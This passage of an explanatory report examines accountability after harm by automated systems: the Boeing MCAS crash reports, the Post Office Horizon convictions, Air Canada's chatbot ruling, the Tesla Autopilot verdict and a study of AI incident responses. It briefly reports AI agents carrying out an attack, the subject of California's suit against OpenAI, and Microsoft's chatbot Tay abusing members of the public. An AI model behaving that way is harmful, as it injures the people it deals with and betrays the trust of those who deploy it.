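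The Ethiopian report names MCAS as the probable cause. According to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, a blog post about the dispute, all ten contributing factors in the report concern MCAS and Boeing. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* lists reliance on a single sensor among them.

France's investigation bureau, which also took part, thought the crew's inadequate actions had played a role, especially before MCAS first activated. The French and American agencies both suggested that Ethiopian Airlines had not properly trained its pilots in the procedure Boeing recommended after the first crash. The NTSB also said the report was misleading about a lack of information on MCAS, since Boeing had sent that information to every airline with a MAX four months before the Ethiopian crash.

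That last point weakens the criticism of the omission in the November directive, though information sent to an airline does not always reach its pilots in a usable form. The Ethiopian crew apparently did switch off the electric trim, as the checklist required, but could not move the stabiliser by hand at the speed they were flying. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, said that leaving out the other factors meant missing important safety lessons. He had no obvious reason to defend Boeing, since Airbus is its main rival. An airline that reads only the Ethiopian report could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to change once Boeing has repaired MCAS.

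### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

In the Post Office case, people went to prison because courts blamed them for a software fault. From 1999, the British Post Office required the self-employed operators of its branches to keep their accounts on Horizon, ordinary accounting software built by Fujitsu that did not use AI. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office treated these as the operators' debts and often as evidence of theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

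A legal presumption helped the Post Office win its Horizon prosecutions. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it burdensome and ineffective. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence otherwise.

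Suppose Horizon shows that a branch should hold £10,000, but the operator can find only £7,000. The prosecutor produces the record, and the court presumes it is accurate. The operator can challenge this presumption by pointing to evidence of a fault. If she does, the prosecutor has to prove that the system was reliable. But the evidence is in error logs that Fujitsu and the Post Office hold. Without it, she can only deny taking the £3,000, which is weak evidence because a guilty operator would deny it too.

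Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for more of Horizon's data before her trial in 2010. A jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

The presumption that a machine was working properly is sensible because most machines are, and few trials could proceed if prosecutors had to prove it for every till, phone and breathalyser. The presumption does the most harm when one side controls both the machine and the evidence about it, as the Post Office did. A court could keep the presumption for routine records and still require the owner of a disputed system to disclose its known faults.

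The wrong attribution also hid the evidence that could have corrected it. Each conviction was recorded as one person's dishonesty, and many operators recalled being told that nobody else had reported such problems. A hundred shortfalls would have suggested a software fault if they had been treated as unexplained, but because they were treated as thefts, they suggested a need for more prosecutions.

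In 2019, in a case brought by more than 500 operators, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and that its first version was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits these operators better than it fits Vasquez in Tempe, because most of them did nothing wrong and could not have seen or stopped the fault.

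### A chatbot's words and its owner's liability

A company can also make the opposite error by blaming a machine for its own failure. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. A page linked in its answer correctly stated that the airline did not give bereavement refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

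Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission", though the airline may not have made the claim so directly. In February 2024, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

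The tribunal reached this result without finding out why the chatbot was wrong. It asked whether the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, whether it had taken reasonable care to give accurate information, and whether he had reasonably relied on the answer. A faulty model, an outdated document or a badly written script would all have led to the same order. Courts can often settle responsibility without knowing the technical cause, but other airlines then learned from the decision only that they must answer for their chatbots, not how to make them more accurate.

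California's attorney general is relying on a similar idea in a much larger case. In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents, alleging that the agents' conduct was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards.

### Dividing fault by percentage

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury could assign fault to both the driver and Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

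In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and McGee had already settled. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which do not depend on the split.

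These percentages compare fault and do not measure causation. If McGee had watched the road, the crash would almost certainly not have happened, so he was a cause in full. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's design was a cause as well, because the car lacked three features. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, these were:

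- a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot;
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

The three measures pass the but-for test to different degrees. Braking could have prevented the collision directly, if it had worked while McGee was pressing the accelerator. A camera might have warned him before he reached the intersection. The restriction on Autopilot would have helped only if McGee would have driven more carefully without it. His testimony that he had trusted the technology too much suggests he might have.

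The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla, argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Missing features can contribute to a crash even if every car lacks them, but the argument matters under Florida law, which judges a design by the technical knowledge of the time. The Chamber also notes that cars designed to brake for objects outside the lane could stop for hazards that aren't there and be hit from behind. McGee was accelerating manually, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, so ordinary drivers might not have expected the car to stop itself.

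The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla does not deserve punishment, partly because the driver was primarily responsible. That reasoning is weak because punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved, and a company can be reckless even when the driver behaved worse and bears more of the fault. The plaintiffs could point to Tesla's marketing. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes a 2016 promotional film in which Tesla used staged footage and told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

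In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The appeals court could uphold the verdict, reduce the punitive damages or clear Tesla, so the 33 per cent figure is not yet final.

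### Who responds after AI does harm

Most AI incidents never reach a jury. *From Incidents to Insights* examined who takes responsibility for those that don't, using all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The researchers sorted the incidents by who was harmed and by whether anyone could identify the developer and the deployer. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents with at least one report that editors had tagged as a response. Finally, they compared similar incidents with and without a response.

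The database defines a response as an official public statement from an organisation allegedly responsible for the AI. Only five of the 163 reports tagged as responses, or about 3 per cent, met that definition. Most of the others described what victims, parents or legislators had done, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist. In those answers, companies often blamed someone else. For example, after a hospital tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, its developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor the tool to their own practice.

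The five official responses included Microsoft's blog post about its chatbot Tay and a security company's report on a robot that collided with a toddler. The companies said they intended to learn, but gave no useful account of what they had learned or would do differently. An engineer elsewhere could not have used any of the responses to avoid the same failure.

*From Incidents to Insights* also found that knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Incidents in which one organisation both developed and deployed the AI made up 45 per cent of the database but only 33 per cent of the incidents with responses. Incidents in which the developer and deployer were both unknown, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4 per cent of the database but 29 per cent of those with responses.

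The first difference, about 16 of 48 incidents where one would expect about 22, is small enough to be chance. The second, about 14 where one would expect four or five, is too large to be chance, but timing could explain part of it. Editors began tagging responses in 2023, just as deepfakes were becoming common, so older incidents involving known companies were less likely to be tagged. An unknown scammer cannot issue a statement, so these responses came from other people. They show that the public demanded accountability, but nobody responsible had accepted any.

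The researchers found tentative signs that companies respond more fully when their systems harm organisations than when they harm users. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused members of the public, but opened an official inquiry within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. That comparison rests on very few cases, and the two incidents happened years apart. The database also depends largely on English-language news, so it would miss a company that privately apologised and repaired its product.

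### Why aviation separates learning from blame

International rules require countries to keep air-safety investigations separate from any process that assigns blame or liability. American law goes further and bars the NTSB's conclusions about cause from lawsuits for damages, although it allows the agency's factual findings.

The main reason to separate safety investigations from legal proceedings is that investigators need people to talk. A mechanic who forgot to tighten a bolt may admit it if doing so will lead to a better checklist, but not if it will lead to a prison sentence. Separation also lets investigators name a factor that was nobody's fault. According to the Lion Air report, Boeing's assumption about pilots was consistent with the industry's guidelines. In a safety report, this was a reason to change the guidelines, though it would have helped Boeing's defence in court.

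Critics object that an inquiry without blame can protect companies. A manufacturer usually takes part in the investigation of its own product, while victims' families do not. If the final report lists nine factors without ranking them, each organisation can blame the others. Criminal law did little to correct this in Boeing's case. In 2021, the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors tried only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

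Lawsuits can reveal information that a safety investigation does not publish. Electrek argues that the Benavides verdict matters because a jury saw Tesla's internal evidence and compared the company's marketing with what the system did. But such trials are rare. Insurance Journal notes that the many earlier lawsuits against Tesla over self-driving features had ended before trial, and a company that settles can usually keep its evidence private.

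The objection is therefore strongest when a blame-free inquiry is the only inquiry. Aviation's rules allow others, since courts can hear claims about the same crash and gather their own evidence. The airline that employs the mechanic also does not need the protection he does. An investigator could promise the mechanic that his statement will not be used against him, and still require the airline to hand over its maintenance records and publish what they show.

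Outside transport, few AI incidents get an investigator with such powers. Reporting duties may provide some of the evidence, but when a company reviews its own incident without blame and keeps the findings private, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage, only that company learns from it. If Boeing had handled the Lion Air crash this way, the public record might have contained little more than a bulletin about a checklist.
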